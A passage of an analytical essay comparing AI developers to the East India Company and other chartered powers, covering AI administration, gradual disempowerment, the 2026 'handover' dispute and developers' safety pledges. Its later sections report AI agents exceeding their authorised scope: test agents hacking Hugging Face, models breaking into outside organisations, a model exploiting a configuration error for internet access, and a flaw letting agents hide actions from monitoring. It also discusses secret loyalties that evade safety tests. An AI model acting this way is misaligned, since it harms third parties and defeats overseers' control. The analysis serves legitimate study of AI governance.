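Burke's 1783 speech supported a bill to transfer the government of India from the Company to commissioners chosen by Parliament. The bill failed in the Lords and the ministry fell. A milder law, the India Act of 1784, created a board of six commissioners in London to supervise the Company's political decisions, and left the directors with the trade and most appointments. The Act also banned wars of conquest, but the Company's governors fought several more, partly because it took about ten months to send a question to London and get an answer.

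Internal reform worked better. Lord Cornwallis, governor-general from 1786 to 1793, raised officials' pay and stopped tax collectors from trading privately. He also barred Indians from nearly all senior posts. In 1806 the Company opened a college in England, where recruits spent about two years studying law, economics and Indian languages. The directors chose the recruits until 1853, when Parliament introduced a competitive examination instead. By then the Company probably had better-trained officials than the British government, which still gave out many jobs as favours.

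Parliament gradually took away the Company's trade as well. British merchants and manufacturers wanted to sell to India themselves, and they could lobby against the Company each time it had to ask for a new charter, about every twenty years. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and with China in 1833, when the Company stopped trading altogether. That removed the conflict between merchant and sovereign in the form Smith had described, but shareholders continued to receive 10.5 per cent a year, now out of Indian taxes.

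Better administration didn't make people accept the Company's rule. In May 1857 Indian soldiers at Meerut mutinied, partly over rifle cartridges they believed contained cow and pig fat. Peasants, landowners and princes across northern India joined them, many because the Company had taken their land or annexed their state. British forces took more than a year to put down the revolt and killed a great many civilians, though nobody has a reliable total. In 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's territory and army to the Crown.

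The Crown's government was no more accountable to Indians than the Company had been, because they couldn't dismiss a viceroy either. In 1876–78, under the Crown, a famine in southern and western India probably killed more than five million people. Company rule was bad for Bengal partly because a company was in charge and partly because the people had no say, and replacing the company with a foreign government fixed only the first problem.

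### A company that governed less

Charles II chartered the Hudson's Bay Company in 1670 and gave it the right to govern a huge territory in what is now Canada, but for most of two centuries it hardly tried to. Smith reports that it kept only about 120 people in its settlements and had capital of no more than £110,000. It depended on Indigenous hunters for furs, and they could often sell to its French or Canadian rivals instead.

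When the Hudson's Bay Company did try to enforce its trading monopoly, it found that it had little power to do so. In 1849 it prosecuted a trader named Guillaume Sayer at Red River, near modern Winnipeg. Several hundred armed Métis, people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, gathered outside the court. The jury convicted Sayer, but the company didn't dare ask for a punishment, and people traded freely from then on. The company gave up its territory to Canada under an 1869 deal and continued as a retailer until 2025. An AI developer that needed as much local cooperation might be fairly harmless as a government, because it would have little power over the people it governed.

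### Facebook's currency

In June 2019 Facebook, now called Meta, announced Libra, a digital currency that its more than two billion users could send to one another like a message. Bank deposits and government bonds in several currencies would back it. A Swiss association would manage it. The association had 28 founding members, including Visa, Mastercard and Uber, and Facebook would have only one vote.

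A popular world currency would have given the association some of a central bank's power, even though Facebook wasn't trying to govern a country. If people in a country with high inflation had moved their savings into Libra, for example, their central bank would have had less control over interest rates.

Governments objected almost at once. France's finance minister said in September that he couldn't allow Libra in Europe. In October two American senators warned Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Stripe that regulators would closely examine all their payment business if they took part, and all three left the project within days.

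In 2020 the association dropped its plan for one world currency in favour of several coins, most of them tied to a single national currency, and renamed the project Diem. The next year it moved to the United States and arranged for a Californian bank, Silvergate, to issue a dollar coin. American regulators still wouldn't approve it. In January 2022 the association sold its technology to Silvergate for about $200 million, having never issued a coin.

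David Marcus, who had led the project at Facebook, later claimed that the Federal Reserve had been ready to allow a limited launch until the Treasury secretary objected for political reasons. Marcus was not a neutral witness, but even if he was right, several officials had the power to block the launch.

Regulators stopped Libra mainly because it needed banks and payment companies that couldn't operate without regulatory approval. The regulators also acted before anyone relied on it. Parliament first intervened in the East India Company's affairs when Britain's finances were already tied to Bengal's, and it had to rescue the company it wanted to discipline.

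Facebook found it much easier to deal with an overseer it had created than with central banks, because it could decide what that overseer reviewed. Stanger describes the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up in 2020 to review decisions about what users could post. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the rules on speech without consulting the board.

### What could still correct a developer

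The East India Company's creditors forced its first reform, eight years after it took over Bengal's taxes. Leading AI developers still need outside money too, and far more of it. But creditors want to be repaid, and in Bengal taxpayers supplied the money. A developer whose AI did much of a country's work might also earn enough to stop borrowing.

Parliament could set new terms for the Company every twenty years or so, when its charter expired and it had to ask for another. Today's legislatures lack that advantage over an AI developer, because its corporate charter normally has no end date. A licence to run its most capable models could have one, however, and Marcuzzi and Terzi suggest using government contracts with SpaceX in much the same way.

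Parliament was also fairly safe from the Company's armies, which were in India, so the Company had to use bribes instead. Marcuzzi and Terzi describe a 1693 inquiry that found it had been paying members of Parliament, and at one point nearly a quarter of all members owned its shares. An AI developer could lobby too, but it might also run the computers that the legislature and the police depend on.

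Countries that only buy the developer's AI would be in a weaker position. *The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 paper, argues that AI companies are repeating the Company's path from trade to government in countries that can't inspect, copy or refuse their models. Citizens of those countries can't vote for the legislature that regulates the developer, just as Bengalis couldn't vote for Parliament.

Rivals helped to end the Company's monopoly because they wanted its customers. AI developers have plenty of rivals at present, but a decisive strategic advantage would leave one developer with none. Rivalry between countries, though, can make governments reluctant to restrain a company. Marcuzzi and Terzi argue that Britain hesitated to restrain the Company for fear of losing ground to other European powers, and American officials could make the same argument about China.

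A revolt ended the East India Company's rule. The revolt was so dangerous because the Company relied on the people it governed to fight for it. In 1857, Indian soldiers in its territory outnumbered British ones by more than five to one. A developer with an army of drones wouldn't have that weakness, but until it also had machines to replace the people who made its chips and ran its power stations, they could refuse to work.

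## What changes when AI systems do the administering

Lenin, Mao and the East India Company all had to govern through people, who needed training and pay, sometimes refused orders, and knew things their superiors didn't. An AI developer would give much of the work of governing to AI systems. That would remove some of the limits earlier rulers faced, but would probably make other limits worse.

| Constraint | How it limited human rulers | Likely effect of AI |
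| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | New rulers had to keep officials who knew the work | Mostly removes it |
| Loyalty | Soldiers and clerks could refuse orders | Removes it, if training works and machines can also do the physical work |
| Information | Nobody at the centre knew enough about local conditions | Eases it, but people can still mislead the government |
| Error | Officials made mistakes, though mostly different ones | Makes it worse, because copies share mistakes |
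| Oversight | Rulers could roughly judge their officials' advice | Makes it worse |

### Staff

Weber noticed that new rulers keep the old officials because the rulers don't know the files themselves. The Bolsheviks had to hire the tsar's officers for a similar reason, and the East India Company spent about two years training each recruit at its college. An AI developer could avoid most of this need to keep old officials or train new ones. If one AI system can do a tax inspector's job, the developer can run as many copies as it has chips for, and every copy starts work fully trained.

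Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) estimates that AI companies could probably run millions or even billions of AI copies by 2030, if each copy needed only as much computing as a human brain. Estimates of how much computing a brain does differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so this could be far too high. But a government could replace its office staff with far fewer copies. If Corrin replaced 300,000 staff who each work 1,750 hours a year, it would need about 60,000 copies, even if they worked no faster than people, because a copy can work all 8,760 hours in a year.

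Nurses, police officers and road crews would be harder to replace. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 once factories mass-produce them. But robots can't match people at every task without significant technical progress.

Experienced officials also know things that nobody wrote down. A clerk in the land office may remember that the surveyor guessed the boundaries of one valley in 1987. Corrin's AI could ask her, but she has little reason to help a system that is about to take her job.

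Whoever governs next could again need experienced staff. If Corrin leaves after three years, the clerks will have retired or found other work, so the new government may have to keep Corrin's AI, much as the Bolsheviks had to keep the tsar's officers.

### Loyalty

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Forethought argues that this spreads power through a society, because any of these people can refuse. Once AI can do their jobs, a leader could replace them with systems loyal only to him. Strikes and civil disobedience would do him little harm, and he could discard even the allies who helped him win.

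If AI systems replaced human soldiers, a ruler would no longer be vulnerable to mutiny. The East India Company lost its territory after its own soldiers mutinied. But the change would also remove a check that protects everybody else, because soldiers who can mutiny can also refuse to fire on a crowd.

People's ability to refuse unlawful orders is a strong check because an order usually needs many people to carry it out. Suppose an unlawful order needs 1,000 people, and each has only a 1 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If 1,000 copies of one AI system do the work instead, with the same 1 per cent chance of refusing but all responding alike, the chance that none refuses is 99 per cent. People in an army influence one another, so the chance that they all comply would be higher than this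 calculation suggests. A single refusal doesn't always stop an order either. But any one of the thousand people might go to a judge or a newspaper, which gives a leader planning something unlawful good reason to worry.

Copies could also be more reliable than people at refusing unlawful orders. If the developer trained its system to refuse them, and the training worked, all 1,000 copies would refuse, and the leader couldn't turn to more obedient ones. So a great deal depends on who decides what the system obeys, and on whether outsiders can check.

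Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, since there will be pressure to make them follow the law. It worries more about haste and ambiguity. In one of its scenarios, officials facing a hostile power rush to buy military robots. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. This becomes a problem when the head of state gives an illegal order. Forethought also warns that a developer's leaders could give AI systems a secret loyalty that safety tests would miss.

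It recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. This would restore some of the independence that human soldiers had, though probably less than it appears, because the chief executives of three suppliers are easier to pressure than 1,000 soldiers.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

A ruler who replaced his staff with AI would depend on the AI. Forethought notes that someone could stage a coup with AI systems that only seemed to share his goals, and rule until the systems took power for themselves. Today's systems are much less capable, but they don't always stay within the limits their makers set.

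In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's test agents went rogue and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports. The hack was one of several incidents that summer that made people in Silicon Valley fear losing control of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

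Human officials sometimes exceed their orders too. But a tax inspector who wanted several hundred colleagues to help him break into another organisation would have to persuade them, and any of them might report him. Copies of one AI system might need no persuading, because whatever leads one copy to attempt a break-in could lead the others to do the same.

The incident shows that hundreds of agents can at the same time go beyond what their maker wanted, which is what rulers have often feared most about their soldiers. It does not show that AI civil servants would revolt. These agents were in a test, and agents that handle pension claims may have much less occasion to hack anything.

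Perfect obedience wouldn't make such systems safe either. The Harvard Crimson also mentions a hacker who used AI agents in October to break into more than a hundred companies' websites, and those agents seem to have done what their user wanted.

### Information

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planners can't collect the knowledge they need. Much of it is about particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Millions of people each know a little of it, and it changes from day to day. Statistics leave most of it out, because they add together things that differ in ways that matter.

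Prices let people use this knowledge without anybody collecting it. In Hayek's example, if a source of tin disappears, the price rises and users all over the world use less. They don't need to know what happened to the source, and nobody needs to tell them which uses to give up.

James Scott, a political scientist, described a related problem in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Governments simplify what they rule so that officials far away can understand it. Permanent surnames, standard weights and maps of land ownership helped officials tax and conscript people they had never met. The worst harm comes when officials change the world to fit the simplified version. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony measured forests by the timber they yielded and replanted them as rows of a single kind of tree. The first crop grew very well, but later crops were much poorer, partly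 because the foresters had cleared the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil healthy.

Hayek and Scott wrote about governments that ran on paper. A forester with two clerks has to reduce a forest to a few numbers, but an AI system could keep a record of every tree. It could read every complaint in full and compare harvest reports with satellite images, a check that would have exposed China's false figures in 1958. Corrin could write a different rule for each village, so it would have less reason to make the villages alike. This seems to answer much of Scott's argument and a fair part of Hayek's.

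It doesn't fully deal with preferences. People often don't know how much they want something until they have to give up something else for it. A woman may tell Corrin she would love a midnight bus, and then never take it. Corrin could learn from what people choose, and might predict their choices very well. But if it began to decide for them, they would make fewer choices for it to learn from, and its predictions would slowly go out of date.

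People also have reasons to mislead a government. Scott gives the example of a French tax based on the number of doors and windows in a house, which indicated the house's size well until people started building with fewer openings. Or suppose Corrin can afford one flood barrier and asks 200 villages how badly they need it. Every village will say its need is desperate, and the drones Corrin can use to measure the river can't measure what each village would sacrifice for the barrier.

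Economists have designed mechanisms that give people no reason to lie about what they want. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by misstating what the prize is worth to them. Corrin could run thousands of such auctions a day. But a rich village would outbid a poor one that needed the barrier more, and Corrin would be relying on prices again, as Hayek recommended.

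The people Corrin governed would have AI too, and could use it to produce very convincing false accounts. Corrin might then still not know enough to govern, even if it knew more than any earlier government.

Better information can also remove people's protection against their government. Russian peasants forced the Bolsheviks to give up grain requisitioning in 1921 partly by hiding their grain, which would be much harder with drones overhead. And a government that knows what is wrong may still do nothing, as Mao did after his defence minister told him about false harvest reports during the Great Leap Forward.

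### Error

Suppose 10,000 officials each decide one pension claim a day, and each has a 1 per cent chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others. On average they make 100 mistakes a day. The standard deviation, which measures how far the daily total typically is from the average, is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. On about 95 days in 100, they make between 80 and 120 mistakes.

Now suppose Corrin replaces them with 10,000 identical copies of one AI system, which also have a 1 per cent chance of error but always err together. On 99 days out of 100 they make no mistakes, and on the other day they get all 10,000 claims wrong. The average is still 100 errors a day, but the standard deviation is 10,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 995.

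Real copies wouldn't all be right or wrong together, because the claims differ. But even a correlation of only 0.01 between any two copies' errors would raise the standard deviation to about 100, ten times what it would be if the errors were independent.

Sometimes this doesn't matter. If each mistake costs $50 and Corrin can easily put it right, 10,000 mistakes on one day in every hundred cost no more than 100 mistakes every day. It matters when the harm grows faster than the number of mistakes. Relatives and charities can help 100 families who have lost their income, but perhaps not 10,000 on the same morning. A country can survive if a few farms plant the wrong crop, but not if they all do.

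Shared errors also weaken appeals. Corrin wrongly decides an average of 100 claims a day. If all of those claimants appeal to a human judge who has an independent 1 per cent chance of error, about one of the wrong decisions will stand. If another copy of the same AI hears the appeals and reasons in the same way, all 100 will stand.

Australia's Robodebt scheme showed how far one mistake can spread, though it used a simple formula rather than AI. From 2016, the government took people's income for the year, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared it with the benefits they had claimed. Someone who earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, and claimed benefits while out of work for the rest, appeared to have earned $500 every fortnight. The system then billed them for some of those benefits. Officials had used averages before, but had usually looked into each case. The government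 stopped relying on the formula alone in late 2019, and the next year it agreed to refund about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million.

A shared mistake is at least easy to correct once somebody admits it. Corrin could fix every copy overnight, whereas retraining 10,000 officials might take years. But the people in charge can delay the correction, as they did with Robodebt, which ran for more than three years despite thousands of complaints and warnings from lawyers.

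Using several different AI systems would help. Splitting the claims equally among three systems would reduce the standard deviation from 995 to about 575 if their errors were unrelated. In practice the errors would probably be related, because developers train their models on much of the same text. Elliot Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that when two models both got an answer wrong on one set of test questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

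### Oversight

Rulers have always relied on people who know more than they do. A king who knows nothing about engineering can check an engineer's advice by asking a second engineer, or by waiting to see whether the bridge stands. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of good government tacitly depend on the rough similarity between minds that makes such checks possible. For example, Pettit wants people to be able to contest arbitrary interference, which requires them to recognise when interference is arbitrary. Raz's test of authority requires people to judge whether following the authority has worked out well.

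Rost imagines a superintelligence with a limited mandate to govern and applies six tests to it.

| Test | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy | Can citizens follow the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | No structural failure |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | No structural failure |
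| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Limited scope | Does it handle only what lower levels of government can't? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Does it cope under stress without collapsing? | Fails, but better design might help |

Passing the accountability and corrigibility tests isn't very reassuring. Rost says researchers still don't know whether a system capable enough to resist correction can be made to accept it. The paper rejects any proposal that fails even one test, though it admits that existing institutions such as central banks don't fully pass all six.

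Its most important finding is that the tests tend to fail together. A parliament can question a central bank's governor, a court can review whether the bank exceeded its powers, and everyone can see the inflation rate. If one of these checks misses a problem, another may catch it. If a superintelligence were in charge, the checks would all depend on the same human ability to understand what it was doing, so a subtle enough mistake or deception might get past all of them. The appeals court staffed by copies has a similar problem, except that here the human overseers share the weakness.

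Rost probably overstates how much people need to understand, because they can often check an answer they couldn't have found. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic used Claude to cut its proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so mathematicians mainly have to make sure that the final statement is the one they wanted to prove. But no program can check whether Corrin was right to close 300 village schools, and the children will have grown up before anyone can judge the results.

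This is a problem for the developer as well as everyone else. Suppose Corrin's AI sends its directors 200 recommendations a month. In the first month they reject ten, and nine of those rejections turn out to be mistakes. After two years they reject none. Deferring to the AI is sensible, since their judgement has a worse record than the AI's, but it is no longer clear that they are governing.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. Corrin's directors still have formal authority. If the AI faithfully pursues the goals they gave it, they also keep some real authority, because they choose the goals. If it doesn't, the AI governs, and the directors might not find out, because they would rely on the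 AI's own reports.

AI developers already depend a good deal on their systems. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, according to The Straits Times. Claude can write code without deciding what to build, and engineers can review its work. But Amodei has acknowledged that the dependence could go too far. In a post reproduced in full in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he said that AI is very valuable for alignment research, but that developers may not be able to trust its work. He also said Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new generations of models without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

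### Gradual disempowerment

Corrin's directors lose real authority without anyone attacking them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the same could happen to humanity. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these institutions need people to work, buy things, pay taxes, fight and share ideas. If AI does more of this, institutions will have less reason to look after people. People will still be able to vote and spend money, but doing so will influence institutions less, because institutions will no longer depend on their cooperation.

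The changes would also reinforce one another. Companies that earn most of their money from AI could lobby for laws that favour AI, and AI-written media could make those laws seem normal. This could happen without any AI system planning a takeover, and each step might look like an improvement to the people who took it. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of human influence could be permanent.

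In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which gives his own views, Dean Ball of OpenAI describes how this might start in a company whose AI does its research, negotiates its contracts and decides where to invest. If human managers only slow the AI down, they have a strong reason to stop interfering, because competitors that interfere less will do better. When this happens across the economy, people lose control of it without deciding to.

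One objection is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. An AI system loyal to its owners should warn them if they are losing control, and a government could tax AI and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues might reply that a government that lives on AI revenue needs its taxpayers less, much as some oil-rich governments have been able to ignore theirs. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it became rich from oil and stayed democratic. But it was a stable democracy before it found the oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to work, teach and serve in the army.

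Ball's argument depends heavily on competition. Among evenly matched rivals, the danger is that nobody would be able to slow down. A developer with a decisive strategic advantage could choose to keep human judges and managers even if they slowed it down, because it would have no rivals to punish it for the delay. The danger then is that a few people would hold all the power.

### The dispute of November 2026

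In the Harvard lecture behind his essay, given in October, Ball said that people in the AI industry have a "silent consensus" that AI will replace humans as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson, he thought they agreed because they considered this inevitable rather than good.

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the large companies. He said he didn't want rule by a benevolent AI but could see no alternative once superintelligence existed. He preferred it to the outcome he feared most, that everyone might die.

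On 25 November Mills made the dispute public. Her sources said that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Executives at rival companies were objecting in public without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. Earlier that month, OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that he wanted people to have agency over the future. According to The Straits Times, he said that curing cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to give up all control in exchange. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that Amodei had often called for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

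Mills also mentioned an old Anthropic slide that came out in a lawsuit and contained the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Obsolete attributes the slide to Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, and quotes more of it. The phrase appeared in brackets in the middle of a question about the company's vision for a better world in five, ten and fifteen years. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the phrase might have been a goal, a joke or a description of what colleagues already assumed.

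Amodei's earlier remarks are more informative. Mills lists several, including Amodei's statement in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI where lives are at stake. In 2024 Amodei predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. He has also said that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. Most of these remarks are about safety, research and defence rather than who should make law. The economy he imagined in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where AI systems distribute resources, comes much closer to governing.

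In his reply the same day, Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubted the claim, but thought it would be wrong to give up self-determination even if it were true. He said this argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He also pointed out that he had warned in print about AI labs usurping power, which would include a lab that seized power and gave it to its AI.

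Amodei accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling products much like Anthropic's. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with him.

His denial doesn't contradict Mills's report about his employees. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, says people familiar with the company's discussions still described the belief as common there. Those people are anonymous, and rival companies have a commercial reason to make Anthropic look dangerous. thezvi thinks the critics are wrong because Anthropic has no plan either to carry out a handover or to avoid one.

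Amodei's main defence is his distinction between governing and doing tasks. He wants people to keep making political decisions, but he has mixed views on automating tasks. He thinks it may save many lives, but that society may still want to slow it down where it would destroy jobs or let AI improve itself too fast. Castro (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry finds it increasingly difficult to separate governing from doing tasks. Kulveit and colleagues' argument helps explain why, since a government could lose real authority by automating one task after another without ever deciding to let AI govern.

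Amodei expects society, governments, AI companies and individual customers each to decide some cases of which tasks to automate, and doesn't think any single decision-maker should settle them all. This is reasonable for driving or drug design, where people can try different arrangements and compare them, but less convincing for a finance ministry. If the ministry's AI drafts every budget and no minister can judge the drafts well enough to change them, the government will be making the political decisions only formally.

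## How AI developers have used the power they already have

AI developers already make decisions that affect people who never gave them that power. They decide when a model is too dangerous to keep training, who may use it first, and who may inspect their work. They have also made promises to the public, several of which have since become inconvenient to keep.

How AI developers have behaved so far is limited evidence about how they would govern. The leading developers have close rivals, need investors' money and can lose in court, so their good behaviour, like Corrin's good pension service, may not outlast those pressures. Bad behaviour is more informative. Suppose outsiders think Corrin is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy. A trustworthy Corrin would keep a particular promise 95 per cent of the time, and an untrustworthy one would still keep it 80 per cent of the time because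 people are watching. If Corrin keeps the promise, the probability that it is trustworthy rises only from 50 to 54 per cent, but if Corrin breaks it, the probability falls to 20 per cent.

A developer's broken promises can also be a misleading guide to how it would act if it had no competitors. Competition makes some promises hard to keep. Without it, the developer could be more careful, although nobody could force it to be.

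### OpenAI's board crisis

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. When it set up a company in 2019 to raise money, it left the nonprofit's board in control, with a duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

After four of OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. They may have wanted Altman back, but many also hoped to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors, including Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

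The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run OpenAI without its staff and Microsoft's computers. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had formal authority but little real authority. The employees' threat to leave protected Altman. A similar threat could also restrain a chief executive who wanted to do something terrible, at least until AI can do the employees' work.

In May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued in *Two former OpenAI board members say AI firms can't be left to govern themselves* that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit. They had joined the board hoping that OpenAI's structure might become a model for other companies. They came to think that a company's incentives won't always match the public good, so governments need to regulate. The crisis suggests how a board with no financial stake in the company can still lose to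 commercial pressure, since the directors needed the cooperation of people who would gain from a higher share price.

OpenAI's new directors rejected this account. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it came from a breakdown in trust, not from concern about product safety or the company's finances. But a board can't oversee safety if it can't trust what its chief executive tells it, and Toner and McCauley said that Altman's conduct had undermined that oversight. The crisis is only moderate evidence that profit made OpenAI less safe, but much better evidence that a charter can give a board powers it can't use.

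In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. OpenAI said it needed far more money than it had expected, and that investors wanted ordinary shares. The nonprofit kept control largely because the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have legal authority over charities in their states, could have challenged the plan in court. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring that followed in October also left a safety committee at the nonprofit with the power to halt a release.

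### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with the dangers. A new version without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Time magazine that stopping while its competitors carried on wouldn't help anyone. The company also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. In 2023 it had hoped that governments and other companies would adopt similar rules, but they mostly hadn't. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish more about the risks of its models and its plans for reducing them.

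Kaplan's argument is hard to dismiss. If Anthropic had stopped for six months, OpenAI and Google would probably have kept going, and the world would have had equally dangerous models from companies that Anthropic considers less careful. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 as well, and the pledge was valuable mainly because it seemed to apply even when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. People who relied on it have learned that Anthropic may reconsider a promise around the time the promise starts to restrict what it can do.

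The new policy does require more of Anthropic when it is well ahead, which is when a developer would be closest to governing. Anthropic could then slow down without losing the lead to somebody worse. However, Anthropic would judge for itself whether its lead was significant, and it can rewrite the policy again.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work later in the year. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August and postponed its largest planned run. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* adds that smaller-scale training continued and that the company had not paused all research or any customer product. Anthropic stopped its riskier training exercises for several weeks after finding that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests.

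OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

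No regulator ordered any of this, and the companies deserve some credit for it. They also had commercial reasons, since a developer whose agents break into other companies may lose customers and face lawsuits. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and he blamed a culture that puts growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If he can prove this, it would suggest that the pauses came late.

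OpenAI also decided by itself when it was safe to resume. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a review they had carried out earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

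The developers also gave up little progress in these pauses. Eleven days is about a tenth of a four-month lead. If AI made research ten times faster, pausing for 11 days would mean losing 110 days of progress at today's rate, and a chief executive would find it much harder to agree to. No developer is yet known to have stopped for long when stopping might have lost it first place.

### Who received Mythos

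In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to sell to the public. Mythos could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help, including some that people had missed for decades. This ability emerged as the model got better at programming and reasoning, though Anthropic hadn't set out to build a hacking tool.

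Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to organisations that would use it to find and repair software flaws. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Nvidia, and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. It chose them mainly because many people depend on their software.

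Supporters say it was responsible to give defenders a head start because other developers would probably have similar models within months, and eventually anyone would be able to download one. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everybody, attackers and defenders would have started at the same moment, and an attacker needs only one flaw that nobody has repaired. Keeping Mythos secret would have left the flaws in place for someone to find with the next model. A head start for defenders avoids both problems, and it also helps people without access to Mythos. When Apple repairs a flaw in the iPhone, everyone who installs the update is safer.

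The benefit doesn't spread as well when only one organisation uses a piece of software. JPMorgan could use Mythos to check the programs it had written for itself. A bank outside Glasswing couldn't check its own programs this way, but would face the same attackers once similar models became common. Its government might reasonably object that an American company had decided which of the world's banks could prepare.

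In the online magazine Persuasion (2026), Julie Guirado of the Center for Humane Technology argues that Anthropic made a public decision in private. It built a model, Mythos, that could damage power grids and financial markets, judged the danger, chose who would deal with it, and told everyone else afterwards. Unauthorised users got into Mythos a few weeks later anyway. Guirado attributes the problem to every developer's belief that somebody else will build the dangerous model if it doesn't, rather than to bad character. She would require independent testing before release, public reports on risks, protection for whistleblowers, and liability for foreseeable harm. In support of liability, she says that carmakers installed seat belts because they would otherwise have had to pay for injuries.

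Guirado also writes that no independent body evaluated Mythos and no regulator had advance notice. This is probably too strong, because Anthropic said in its announcement that it had been discussing the model with American officials, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested it. But neither the officials nor the institute could have overruled Anthropic, so her main objection still holds.

A health ministry with too little vaccine also has to choose who gets it. It normally publishes its criteria, and an excluded hospital can complain to a minister or a court. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest investors, were among the Glasswing partners. Almost any list of companies that run important software would include them, but a public agency with the same ties would have had to justify including them.

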